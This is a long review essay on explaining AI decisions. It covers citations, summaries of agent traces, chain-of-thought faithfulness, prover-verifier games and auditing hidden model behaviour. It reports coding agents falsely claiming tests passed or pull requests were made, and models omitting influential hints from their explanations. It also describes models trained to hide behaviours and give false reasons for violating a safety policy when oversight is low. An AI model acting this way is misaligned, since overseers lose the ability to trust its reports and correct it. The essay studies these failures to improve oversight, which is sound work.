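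Participants said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people judge the AI's verdicts and may have kept the explanations from misleading them. This is plausible and fits Fok and Weld's thesis, but the study had no comparison group without the documents, so it can't establish how much they helped.

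People also read far more of the evidence than users in some earlier studies, where only 10% to 28% clicked on links to sources. In this study, the documents opened in the same window, next to the claim. If people weigh the effort of checking, as Vasconcelos and colleagues argue, even having to follow a link could discourage them.

### Citations for numbers

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for chatbots that analyse data. It attaches a citation to each number in an answer that shows the calculation behind it. If a chatbot reports that 31.3% of shoppers abandoned their carts, the user can point at the figure to see which visits the system counted and which two percentages it subtracted.

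In each of two experiments, 90 people rated ten statements about an online shop from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). One group saw citations, another saw the computer code behind the statements, and a third saw no explanation. In the first experiment, citations raised the average rating from 0.93 to 2.55, and code raised it to 2.44. But all the statements in that experiment were true, so an explanation that made people believe everything would also have raised the ratings.

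The second experiment is more informative, because four of the ten statements were false. One was that the United States had over 2,000 times as many visits as Colombia, when the real figure was 1,844. Another gave the percentage for customers of all ages as the percentage for customers aged 45 to 70.

| Average rating | Citations | Code | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | 2.79 | 2.40 | 1.11 |
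| False statements | −2.17 | 0.03 | 1.63 |
| Difference | 4.96 | 2.37 | −0.52 |

People without an explanation rated the false statements slightly higher than the true ones. Code helped people tell them apart, and citations helped much more. People who had read the code were on average undecided about the false statements, but they felt they understood the system's steps about as well as people who had seen citations (1.90 and 1.77 on a similar scale). More than half of those who had read the code were beginners at programming or had never programmed.

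However, the citations in this experiment had a large advantage because they were part of a fact-checking tool, which marked each false statement in red along with the figure or step that contradicted it. Participants did not have to find the errors themselves, so their low ratings may mostly show that they believed the tool. The tool also caught every error, so the experiment does not show how people would have reacted to a false statement with an ordinary citation and no red mark. They might have checked the calculation, or they might have taken the missing mark as proof that the number was right.

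## Shortened accounts of what a language model or agent did

An AI agent that books tickets or writes software may take dozens of steps before it reports back. Most agents keep a *trace*, a record of their steps that the user can open, but few users will read it all, and they usually start with a shorter account. Often the language model that did the work also wrote this account. There is usually no stated rule for what a model includes when it summarizes its own work, whereas a designer who cuts a feature attribution to its top three scores can state the rule.

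### The forms an account can take

Suppose a family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, plans to visit the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year. They ask an agent how much they would save by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. The agent could account for its answer in several ways:

| Form | What the family might read | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | "Four visits for two adults is eight tickets. Now the children..." | An influence that the text never mentions |
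| After-the-fact rationale | "Passes are cheaper because you go often" | How the agent really reached the figure |
| Summary of actions | "Opened the website, found the prices, worked out the saving" | A mistake within one of the steps |
| Citations | A link to the page with the prices | What the agent did with the page |
| Requirements and assumptions | "Child's price: not found. Assumed: you live outside Washington State" | An assumption that is not on the list |

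Step-by-step reasoning, also called a *chain of thought*, comes before the answer and can affect it, because the text a model has written becomes part of the input for what it writes next. A rationale written after the answer cannot have affected it.

Citations can be harder to check when the source is a live website. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) point out in *HANSEL* that an agent may have filtered and sorted a page before reading it. Someone who follows the link may see the page without those settings and have to repeat the agent's search to check the answer.

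### What agents' reports leave out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of what the agents did. It used records of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with agents on their own projects. The software around the agents kept the logs, so the agents did not write them.

On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session, or about one in eleven. The figure is low partly because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so a claim like "updated all twelve files" would have counted as one. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so such a report could have covered at most 7% of its log. Readers don't need to know about most actions anyway. When Zhang and colleagues reviewed 96 runs of web agents by hand, they judged that only a quarter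 of the steps mattered for checking the answer.

A report is more worrying if it describes something that never happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich read 99 claims that simple text matching had failed to link to an action, and found support in the log for only 36. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files but not running them. In another, it reported creating a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code), but the log contains no command that would have created one. These figures do not give an overall error rate, because claims that were easy to match are probably more reliable, but someone who reads only the report cannot tell which claims those are.

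The researchers also tested whether reports drift back towards the agent's original plan. They reduced each plan, log and report to a sequence of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then measured how much of the report's sequence appears, in the same order, in the plan and in the log:

drift = (share of the report found in the plan) − (share of the report found in the log)

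Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs the tests. If it reports all three steps, the whole report matches the plan and two-thirds of it matches the log, so the drift is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. The median drift across 2,327 sessions was zero, but drift increased as agents departed further from their plans (rank correlation 0.55). This correlation may partly be a side effect of the measure, because a log with few types of action matches most plans and most reports poorly, and a poor match between report and log raises the drift score. The researchers controlled for the length of the log but not for its variety.

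For *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents. These users questioned the reliability of summaries written by the agent and preferred records of actions they could observe. The researchers built a tool that draws a diagram from those records, and report that people understood an agent's runs more accurately with it than with ordinary logs.

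### Small errors in a long trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser and runs code. Its trace shows the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

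In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, because people are likely to do other things while an agent works. They had to add a Hawaiian pizza to an online shopping cart, save a list of all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website, and answer the question about aquarium passes. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again. But the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

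The errors were small but changed the result. One participant also ordered garlic puffs and fries, read in the trace that the agent had added three items, and believed it, although the cart contained only two. In the recipe task, the agent often did not scroll down to the appetizers. In six of the aquarium attempts, it could not find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed they did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price.

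All this information was in the trace or on the screen, but participants found the trace repetitive and hard to return to after a break. Many looked at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed wrong. This doesn't work when an estimated price looks just like a real one.

### Three ways to summarize a trace

For the second study, the researchers designed three summaries:

- A *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order.
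- A *citation* summary explained the answer in a short text, with links from key phrases to screenshots.
- A *specification* listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, with a tick beside each requirement that the agent had met. Below this, it listed the assumptions the agent had made.

Participants saw finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They could also say that there was not enough information, which counted as the right response for some tasks. The full trace was always available.

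| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly when the agent was wrong | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Judged correctly when the agent was right | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

This is weak evidence for the specification. The percentages in the first row correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. Each design had its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the specification may have scored higher because its errors were easier to spot. Participants also spent longer with it and went back to the full trace eight times, versus four for the flowchart and two for the citations, so some of its advantage may have come from the trace.

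### Why a sensible process reassured people

Participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same.

The trouble is that a sensible process is common to right and wrong answers. An agent that looks up the aquarium's prices, adds up the tickets and subtracts the cost of the passes has a good plan, whether or not it invented one of the prices. Suppose the process looks sensible in 95% of the runs that end in a right answer and 90% of those that end in a wrong one. If the agent is right 60% of the time, seeing a sensible process should raise a person's confidence only slightly:

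(0.95 × 0.6) / (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.4) = 0.61

A flowchart works well for catching flaws in the plan. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the flowchart lacked a step for checking whether a reviewer had children. But the flowchart describes each step in too little detail to show whether it was done well.

A specification lists the requirements of the task instead of the agent's actions, and ticks the ones that were met. If the agent never found the child's price, that requirement is listed without a tick. A flowchart has no natural place to show this, because not finding something isn't a step. One participant preferred the specification for this reason, and said that the other designs conveyed confidence in the result "when there really wasn't any". An unticked requirement serves some of the same purpose as a printed residual, with the advantage that it shows what is missing.

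Participants also praised the lists of assumptions, and two used them to find errors. An assumption such as "you live outside Washington State" reminds the reader that there was another option. One participant complained that citations, by contrast, lead the reader to follow the agent's choices without showing the alternatives.

### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement now had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had not found enough information, or a red cross if the agent had found information that contradicted it. Readers could click on a requirement or assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

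| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they caught an error (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when they missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

With the new interface, people who caught an error did so faster (Hedges' g = −0.65), but accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). People who missed an error were considerably more confident with it that the wrong answer was right (g = 0.85). All of these estimates are rough because the study had so few people. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on time runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the interface may not have saved any time, and the interval for the rise in confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88.

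The published averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from right answers, two of which participants had rejected with the ordinary trace.

The change in confidence matters more. With the ordinary trace, people were 1.4 points more confident when they accepted a right answer than when they accepted a wrong one, so they could have used their doubts to decide which answers to recheck. With the new interface, this difference disappeared, and they were slightly more confident about the wrong answers.

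The researchers suspect that the green ticks raised participants' confidence, but they did not test the interface without ticks. They wrote the specifications by hand but based them on the agent's own trace, so the interface showed a tick even when the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement. The checklist looked like an independent inspection but repeated the agent's claims. Participants also tended to check the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

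*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with a real check. In the study, 36 programmers did coding tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. The researchers had warned them that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, and in some tasks the faulty code passed those checks. Participants failed to fix 43 of 71 such faults, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide, averaging 4.14 when they caught the fault and 3.49 when they missed it. An interface might therefore do better to ask people what they have checked than how sure they are.

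Zhang and colleagues built HANSEL, a tool that picks out the web pages an agent relied on as evidence. It opens live copies with the agent's filters and searches still applied, so a user can correct a wrong setting and see what changes. They compared it with a display of the agent's answer and source links, with the step-by-step trace available in both cases. The 14 participants took an average of 130 seconds to reach correct answers with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it. When the agent was wrong, their accuracy was 68% with HANSEL and 61% without it. Overall accuracy rose from 75.0% to 82.1% with HANSEL, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

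### Whether reasoning mentions what changed the answer

An agent's report can at least be compared with a log. There is no such log of the reasons behind a language model's answer, so researchers have to plant a reason and see whether the model mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint almost certainly influenced it. The researchers then look for the hint in the model's reasoning:

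acknowledgement rate = (switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switched answers)

If a hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 10 of them, the rate is 25%.

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* is the best-known study of this kind. It tested *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out long chains of thought before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so longer reasoning is not a sign of fuller disclosure.

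Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The developer and training method predicted this rate better than model size did. The rate also varied by type of hint: it was 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for hints that suggested what the user believed.

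These rates are less precise than they look because they depend on a judgement about what counts as an acknowledgement. Young notes that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

The results also depend on which text people read. Reasoning models produce a chain of thought and then a separate answer, which often includes a short explanation. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced one of 12 models:

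| | Answer acknowledges the hint | Answer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Chain of thought acknowledges the hint** | 32.3% | 55.4% |
| **Chain of thought doesn't** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have learned about the hint in a third of these cases, compared with nearly nine out of ten for someone who read the full reasoning. So most of the omissions happened when the model turned its reasoning into an explanation for the user. Many people never see the full reasoning. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 11.5% of the records contained any separate reasoning text, and that text was typically about 40 characters long, which suggests it was a summary.

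*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns that a model may mention a hint only to compare it with an answer it has already reached. A low acknowledgement rate is therefore clear evidence that the reasoning is incomplete, but weaker evidence that the stated reasons played no part in the answer. Readers can learn from what the reasoning mentions, but a factor it leaves out may still have influenced the answer.

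*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate reasoning for *legibility*, whether a person can follow it, and *coverage*, whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored highly on difficult problems. But reasoning can be sufficient for an answer without including everything that influenced the model. A sound argument for B has full coverage even if the model started looking for one because of the professor. Similarly, an applicant's income and credit history were sufficient for a loan that her guarantor would also have secured.

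### Finding the steps that mattered

Even if the reasoning is complete, the reader still has to work out which parts of it mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by restarting a model many times from each point in its reasoning. They define the importance of a step as the change it makes to the chance of reaching the final answer:

importance of a step = P(same final answer, restarting after the step) − P(same final answer, restarting before it)

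Each probability is an estimate from 50 restarts. In one geometry problem, two sentences that look equally important on the page had different effects. The probability did not change when the model wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem, but it rose from about 52% to 94% when the model later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A.

Fewer than 2% of the steps written by a small model changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. When other language models tried to identify these steps from the text, the best of them did far worse than the noise in the measurements would have allowed. Training helped them find the crucial steps in solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but much less in correct solutions. (A step can also score zero and still be logically necessary, if the model would almost certainly have written something equivalent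 anyway.)

People seem to find such judgments hard as well. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked participants which steps in a model's reasoning had influenced later ones. They answered correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Sometimes a model appears to weigh up a case, but none of the steps it writes has much effect on its answer. Du and colleagues gave a small reasoning model 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a hint about the verdict. Without the hint, 58% of its responses had at least one step that clearly changed the probability of its final answer, compared with only 15% with the hint.

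Readers are therefore likely to be persuaded by reasoning that tells them little. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants knew they had information about personality that the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw brief reasoning and 81.7% when they saw extensive reasoning. Brief and extensive reasoning made people defer more by almost the same amount, even though they had good grounds to rely on themselves.

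Missing steps are especially easy to overlook. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read chains of reasoning into which researchers had introduced errors. Participants' trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the conclusion, and they rarely noticed missing steps. The researchers suggest that readers supply the missing premise themselves, as people do in ordinary conversation, so an incomplete argument seems complete.

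### Testing an explanation by prediction

A stricter test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict what the model would do if the input changed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a program that looks for odd behaviour in real conversations, edits the prompt and measures the effect. In 26 of 30 attempts, a Google model misstated the range of numbers that a function called randomNum(max, min) could return. When the program renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the model made this mistake once in 30 attempts. A reader could have predicted this drop from an explanation that attributed the mistake to the parameter names, but not from one that attributed it to poor arithmetic.

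The researchers then gave another language model the conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some versions of the test, this second model also had a tool for reading the first model's internal activity, such as one that listed the labels of active sparse autoencoder features. None of the three tools improved the predictions. They usually detected both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that the feature had caused the behaviour.

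*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found better results for models' own explanations. A second model predicted how the first would answer an altered question, and its predictions improved when it could read the first model's explanation of its original answer. This was true for every model tested. So a reader can learn something about a model from its explanation, even though the explanation may omit a hint that changed the answer. But the improvement is an average over many questions, so a reader with a single explanation can't tell whether that one helps.

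### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train models to write text that readers can check more easily. In a *prover-verifier game*, a strong model (the prover) writes solutions, and a weaker model (the verifier) tries to tell which are correct. Researchers first used such games for simple yes-or-no problems, and in 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied them to language models. They rewarded the prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In other rounds, they rewarded it for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier, which gave the verifier practice at catching mistakes. They hoped that if a weak model could check a solution, a person could too.

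A model trained to be both correct and easy to check solves fewer problems than one trained only to be correct, a difference researchers call the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a method that divides the work between two models. A solver aims only for the right answer, and a translator rewrites its solution in a form that the verifier can check. The paper proves that the game's equilibria, the points where no player can do better by changing its own strategy, correspond exactly to translators that are both checkable and faithful to the solver's solution. In the paper's experiments, the method avoided the tax.

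However, the translation is a new text. Like a route drawn on a maze after someone has solved it, it lets a reader check the answer but does not show how the solver found it.

The mathematical guarantees in this field also tend to assume a better verifier than most people are. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person may misjudge a check even when told exactly what to do, and that an honest model may fail to answer a fair question well. Earlier work by the same researchers assumed an ideal verifier and independent rounds of questioning. If a person has a 60% chance of catching a false claim in each round, her chance of catching it over five independent rounds is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. But if she misses it because she doesn't know that Washington residents pay a different price, she will probably miss it in every round, and her chance stays close to 60%.

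## What shortened explanations cost an auditor

Most recipients want an explanation that helps them with the case in front of them. An auditor is looking for reasons that should not be there, so an explanation that suits everyone else may be the wrong one for her. The worry is greatest with filters that select reasons by relevance, and the argument against using them in an audit goes like this:

1. A relevance filter shows the reasons that people expect and accept.
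2. When a model departs from its intended behaviour, it often does so for reasons that nobody expected.
3. The filter therefore tends to remove the evidence that an auditor needs.

For example, the filter hid "Netflix" in the six-word film review. The argument is broadly right, but both premises need qualifying, and the conclusion depends on something they leave out.

### Testing the premises

The premise about filters is true of the one that Lai and colleagues tested, because they trained it on words that people thought should matter. But relevance depends on the question. For an audit of a model that predicts reoffending, they suggest asking auditors which features would be relevant to an *unfair* prediction. The answers might include race, gender and stand-ins such as postcode. A filter based on those answers would show an auditor bad reasons instead of good ones, but only the bad reasons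 that somebody had already thought of.

Many known failures fit the premise about unexpected reasons. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, cite a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which few radiologists would have suspected. But some failures involve reasons anyone would suspect, such as an applicant's sex in a loan decision. In others, the model uses a sensible reason badly. Our film classifier counted "excellent" as praise despite the "not" before it, and a relevance filter would still show "excellent".

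The conclusion also assumes that the unfiltered explanation contained the evidence and that the auditor would have noticed it. If either assumption is false, she loses nothing by seeing the filtered version. Several experiments are relevant to these assumptions, but the first problem to consider is that a model can do the filtering itself.

### When the model hides the reason

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines *select-predict* models, in which one component (the selector) picks some words from a text and another (the predictor) uses them to choose a label. Researchers had treated the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor receives no other input.

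Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a film review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose that "Iran" is a better sign of a negative review in the training data than "disappointed", and that the developers trained the selector to imitate words highlighted by people. People would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason, so the selector can choose "negative" because of "Iran" but pass on only "disappointed", simply because this combination scores well in training. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the label to positive, but an auditor who saw the highlight would think the model had just given too much weight to "disappointed".

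Jacovi and Goldberg also looked for signs that real select-predict models pass on hidden information. They trained a separate classifier to guess a model's output from only the positions of the selected words. For one model of film reviews, the classifier was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They accept that this does not prove that the predictor used the positions, because positive and negative reviews might just have their strongest words in different places. But nothing in the design prevents the predictor from using them, and no reader would think to check. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) reports that such models can add spurious correlations of their own even when the dataset is clean, so better data would not solve the problem.

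Jacovi and Goldberg attribute the problem to readers' habit of assuming that a model has human-like reasons, which they call *social attribution*. Someone who sees a few highlighted words may imagine that the model summarized the review and then judged the summary, or that it reached a verdict and then picked out the evidence. If the model did neither, the explanation can mislead the reader even if it accurately shows which words the predictor received.

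In their view, making explanations more plausible would not help, because the recipient wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it is correct. Recipients may also be easy to persuade. In *HIVE* (2021), which tested explanations of image classifiers, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. In their *predict-select-verify* design, the model chooses a label from the full text, the selector then picks some words, and a check confirms that the model would give the same label to those words alone. This guarantees that the words support the decision, but not that they were the main reason for it, and Jacovi and Goldberg do not claim that the highlights are complete. If "disappointed" is enough for a negative label, it passes the check even if the explanation leaves out "Iran", just as an explanation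 citing the applicant's income and credit history could leave out her guarantor. The auditor would still have to replace "Iran" with "Hawaii" to test whether the place name affects the label.

### Description and persuasion

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) draws a more general distinction between *descriptive* explanations, which are as faithful to the model as their format allows, and *persuasive* ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the recipient's preferences, knowledge or abilities. By this definition, an explanation shortened to make it easier to read is persuasive, even if nobody means to deceive.

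Herman's main worry is that research could gradually shift towards explanations that match what people already believe, without anyone intending it. People tend to understand and trust models that match their expectations, so explanations that match them will do well in user studies. Researchers publish the methods that do well and base new ones on them. Herman presents no data on whether this shift has happened, but the relevance filter shows how it could, because it sometimes raised people's ratings without improving their decisions.

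One of Herman's proposals is to put the recipient's expectations into the method openly, where a designer can control them. A program that fits an explanation to a model would also try to keep this quantity small:

C × Σ (y_user − y_expl)²

Here y_user is the output that the user expects for a case, y_expl is the output that the explanation implies, and C is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly she trusts her own judgement. Suppose a designer adds this to the usual squared error between the explanation and the model. For a single case, the best compromise is

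y_expl = (y_model + C × y_user) / (1 + C)

If the model gives an applicant a 90% chance of refusal, the user expects 10%, and C is 1, the explanation will imply 50%. With C at 0.25, it will imply 74%. The formula changes the explanation most where the model and the user disagree most, which are the cases an auditor would most want to see. A designer could at least set C to zero for the auditor, but the auditor has no such control over a bias that developed gradually through years of user studies.

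### Looking for a cue nobody has mentioned

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal spurious cues that the recipient does not know about. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In each set, they added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training pictures from one category.

They confirmed that a model had learned the cue by adding it to pictures that the model had put in other categories:

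spurious score = P(model switches to the linked category when the cue is added)

A model counted as defective if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and category.

They then compared heatmaps from four methods with an ideal heatmap that highlighted only the cue, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For defective models, the four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on hand X-rays with a tag, but between 0.13 and 0.21 when the cue was a blurred background. So an auditor may well see the tag highlighted, but she is unlikely to notice that a model relies on blur.

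A heatmap that highlights a tag does not prove that the model uses the tag. When the researchers gave tagged X-rays to normal models, which did not use the tag, the heatmaps still scored 0.46 to 0.61 for similarity to an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag.

An auditor who does not know about the tag might look only at X-rays without one. Her only warning would then be that the heatmaps looked wrong. Heatmaps from defective and normal models had similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert her. By their own rule of thumb, however, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so three of the methods did produce different heatmaps for the two kinds of model. The scores do not measure whether a person would recognize the difference as a fault.

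They put this to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues and said nothing to the other. Participants saw one of the following:

- a heatmap
- concept scores, which measure how much a category depends on a concept that the user defines with example pictures
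- the training pictures with the most influence on the output
- the model's predictions alone.

| Median rating | Normal model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the group that was warned and shown concept scores clearly rejected the defective model. Adebayo and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the tools are unreliable when practitioners use them, but the explanations did have some effect. Unwarned participants who saw heatmaps or concept scores gave the defective model a lower median rating than the normal one, while those who saw only predictions rated the two equally. Still, a rating of 3 is the midpoint of the scale, and mild doubt may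 not stop anyone from using a model. A warning alone did not help, since participants who were warned but saw no explanation rated the defective model higher than the normal one.

Concept scores probably worked best after a warning because they cover only the concepts that someone thinks to test. An auditor who doesn't think of hospital tags gets no score for them, and the scores for ordinary medical concepts did not reveal which models were defective. Adebayo and colleagues also tried a method that finds concepts by cutting pictures into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures they tested, and it did not work for stripes or blur.

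The influential training pictures could even be falsely reassuring. For defective models, more of the top-ranked pictures came from the same category as the picture being examined. The pictures shared a planted cue, but such a match would normally suggest that a model has learned the category well.

### Evidence that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, asked whether the evidence was missing from the explanations or whether people couldn't see it. For each of three planted cues, they trained 100 models that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. They then trained a separate classifier to predict from one explanation which kind of model it came from, and tested it on models not used in its training.

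On simple synthetic pictures of shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heatmaps and 80% to 89% with influential training pictures, compared with 50% for guessing. With heatmaps for pictures in the linked category that lacked the cue, it was still right 84% to 90% of the time. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain substantial information about spurious cues in a form that people cannot perceive.

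This is encouraging, but the classifier had learned from the explanations of 70 defective models that all relied on the same cue. An auditor who has only one model and doesn't know the cue has no such collection to learn from.

How much a reader loses to filtering therefore depends on who or what the reader is. An unwarned person may lose little, because she may miss much of the evidence even when it is included. A warned auditor or a program that searches for patterns could have used the evidence that was removed.

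### Tests on language models

In *Pando*, a similar test for language models, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Each input had ten fields, and each rule used one to four of them. A third of the models gave the true rule as their reason, a third confidently gave a false rule, and a third were not trained to give reasons.

In one scenario, the model had to decide whether to violate a safety policy. In the researchers' illustration, it answers yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is high. But its explanation cites the user's lack of authorization, the complexity of the request and the user's low trust score. These factors sound plausible, so a relevance filter could easily let the whole false explanation through.

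The auditor in these tests was also a language model. It saw ten of a model's answers, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and wrote down the rule it thought the model followed. A second language model used that rule to predict 90 further answers. When the models gave true reasons, asking for them worked at least as well as any of the tools. When the reasons were false or absent, feature attributions based on small changes to the input raised prediction accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the output of the less useful tools mostly reflected the input's fields and their values, not which of them decided the answer.

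In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a more open-ended task. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained the models not to admit to it. An investigating agent then had up to ten guesses at the behaviour. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with a tool that used another model to write many different openings for the target to continue. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit.

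Their sparse autoencoder tool had its own filter, which discarded any point in the text where the active features did not share a theme. The researchers thought such points were probably noise. They may be right, but the filter also selects the parts of an explanation that make sense. They report no results without it, so we can't tell whether it removed anything useful.

The agent reliably found some behaviours, including flattery, through ordinary conversation. When misbehaviour is this obvious, an auditor can discover it without an explanation, so she loses little if the explanation is shortened.

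### Selecting the unexpected

One reply to the argument is to reverse the filter and show the auditor whatever is abnormal. Lai and colleagues recommend this for debugging a model. The designer would ask the people debugging it which features the model should *not* use, then give those features priority in the explanation.

This fails when the auditor cannot say in advance what is abnormal. Someone asked to list improper reasons for diagnosing a hip fracture is unlikely to write "the scanner". Lai and colleagues expect people to find the question especially hard without prompts, and suggest showing them the model's explanations and asking which parts look wrong. This is easier because people only have to recognize a bad reason. But the bad reason has to appear in the explanations they are shown, and a small random sample will usually miss a rare cue.

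They also suggest concentrating on cases the model got wrong. This would help with many faults, but not with a cue that makes the model right for the wrong reason, as the webs did for the arthropod program.

*AuditBench* comes close to testing this approach. In one version, the investigating agent could read summaries of 50 conversations with the target model and open the full transcripts. An automatic auditor called Petri had selected these from 106 conversations because they scored highest for being concerning or bizarre. The agent did slightly worse than with chat alone, finding the hidden behaviour in 30.9% of runs instead of 35.5%. It identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but its success with a behaviour labelled "Animal Welfare" fell from 60 runs to 37. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that Petri's standard instructions focus on a narrow range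 of scenarios, many of them about high-stakes sabotage. The selection therefore reflected an earlier choice about what kind of abnormality to look for.

A different approach is to look for reasons that recur, because a spurious cue that a model uses all the time will show up in many explanations. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents a program that does this for sound recordings. It cuts out the segments that explain a classifier's decisions, has several AI models describe them, and uses a language model to find what the descriptions have in common. In tests with planted correlations, it reliably exposed shortcuts such as relying on laughter to detect applause.

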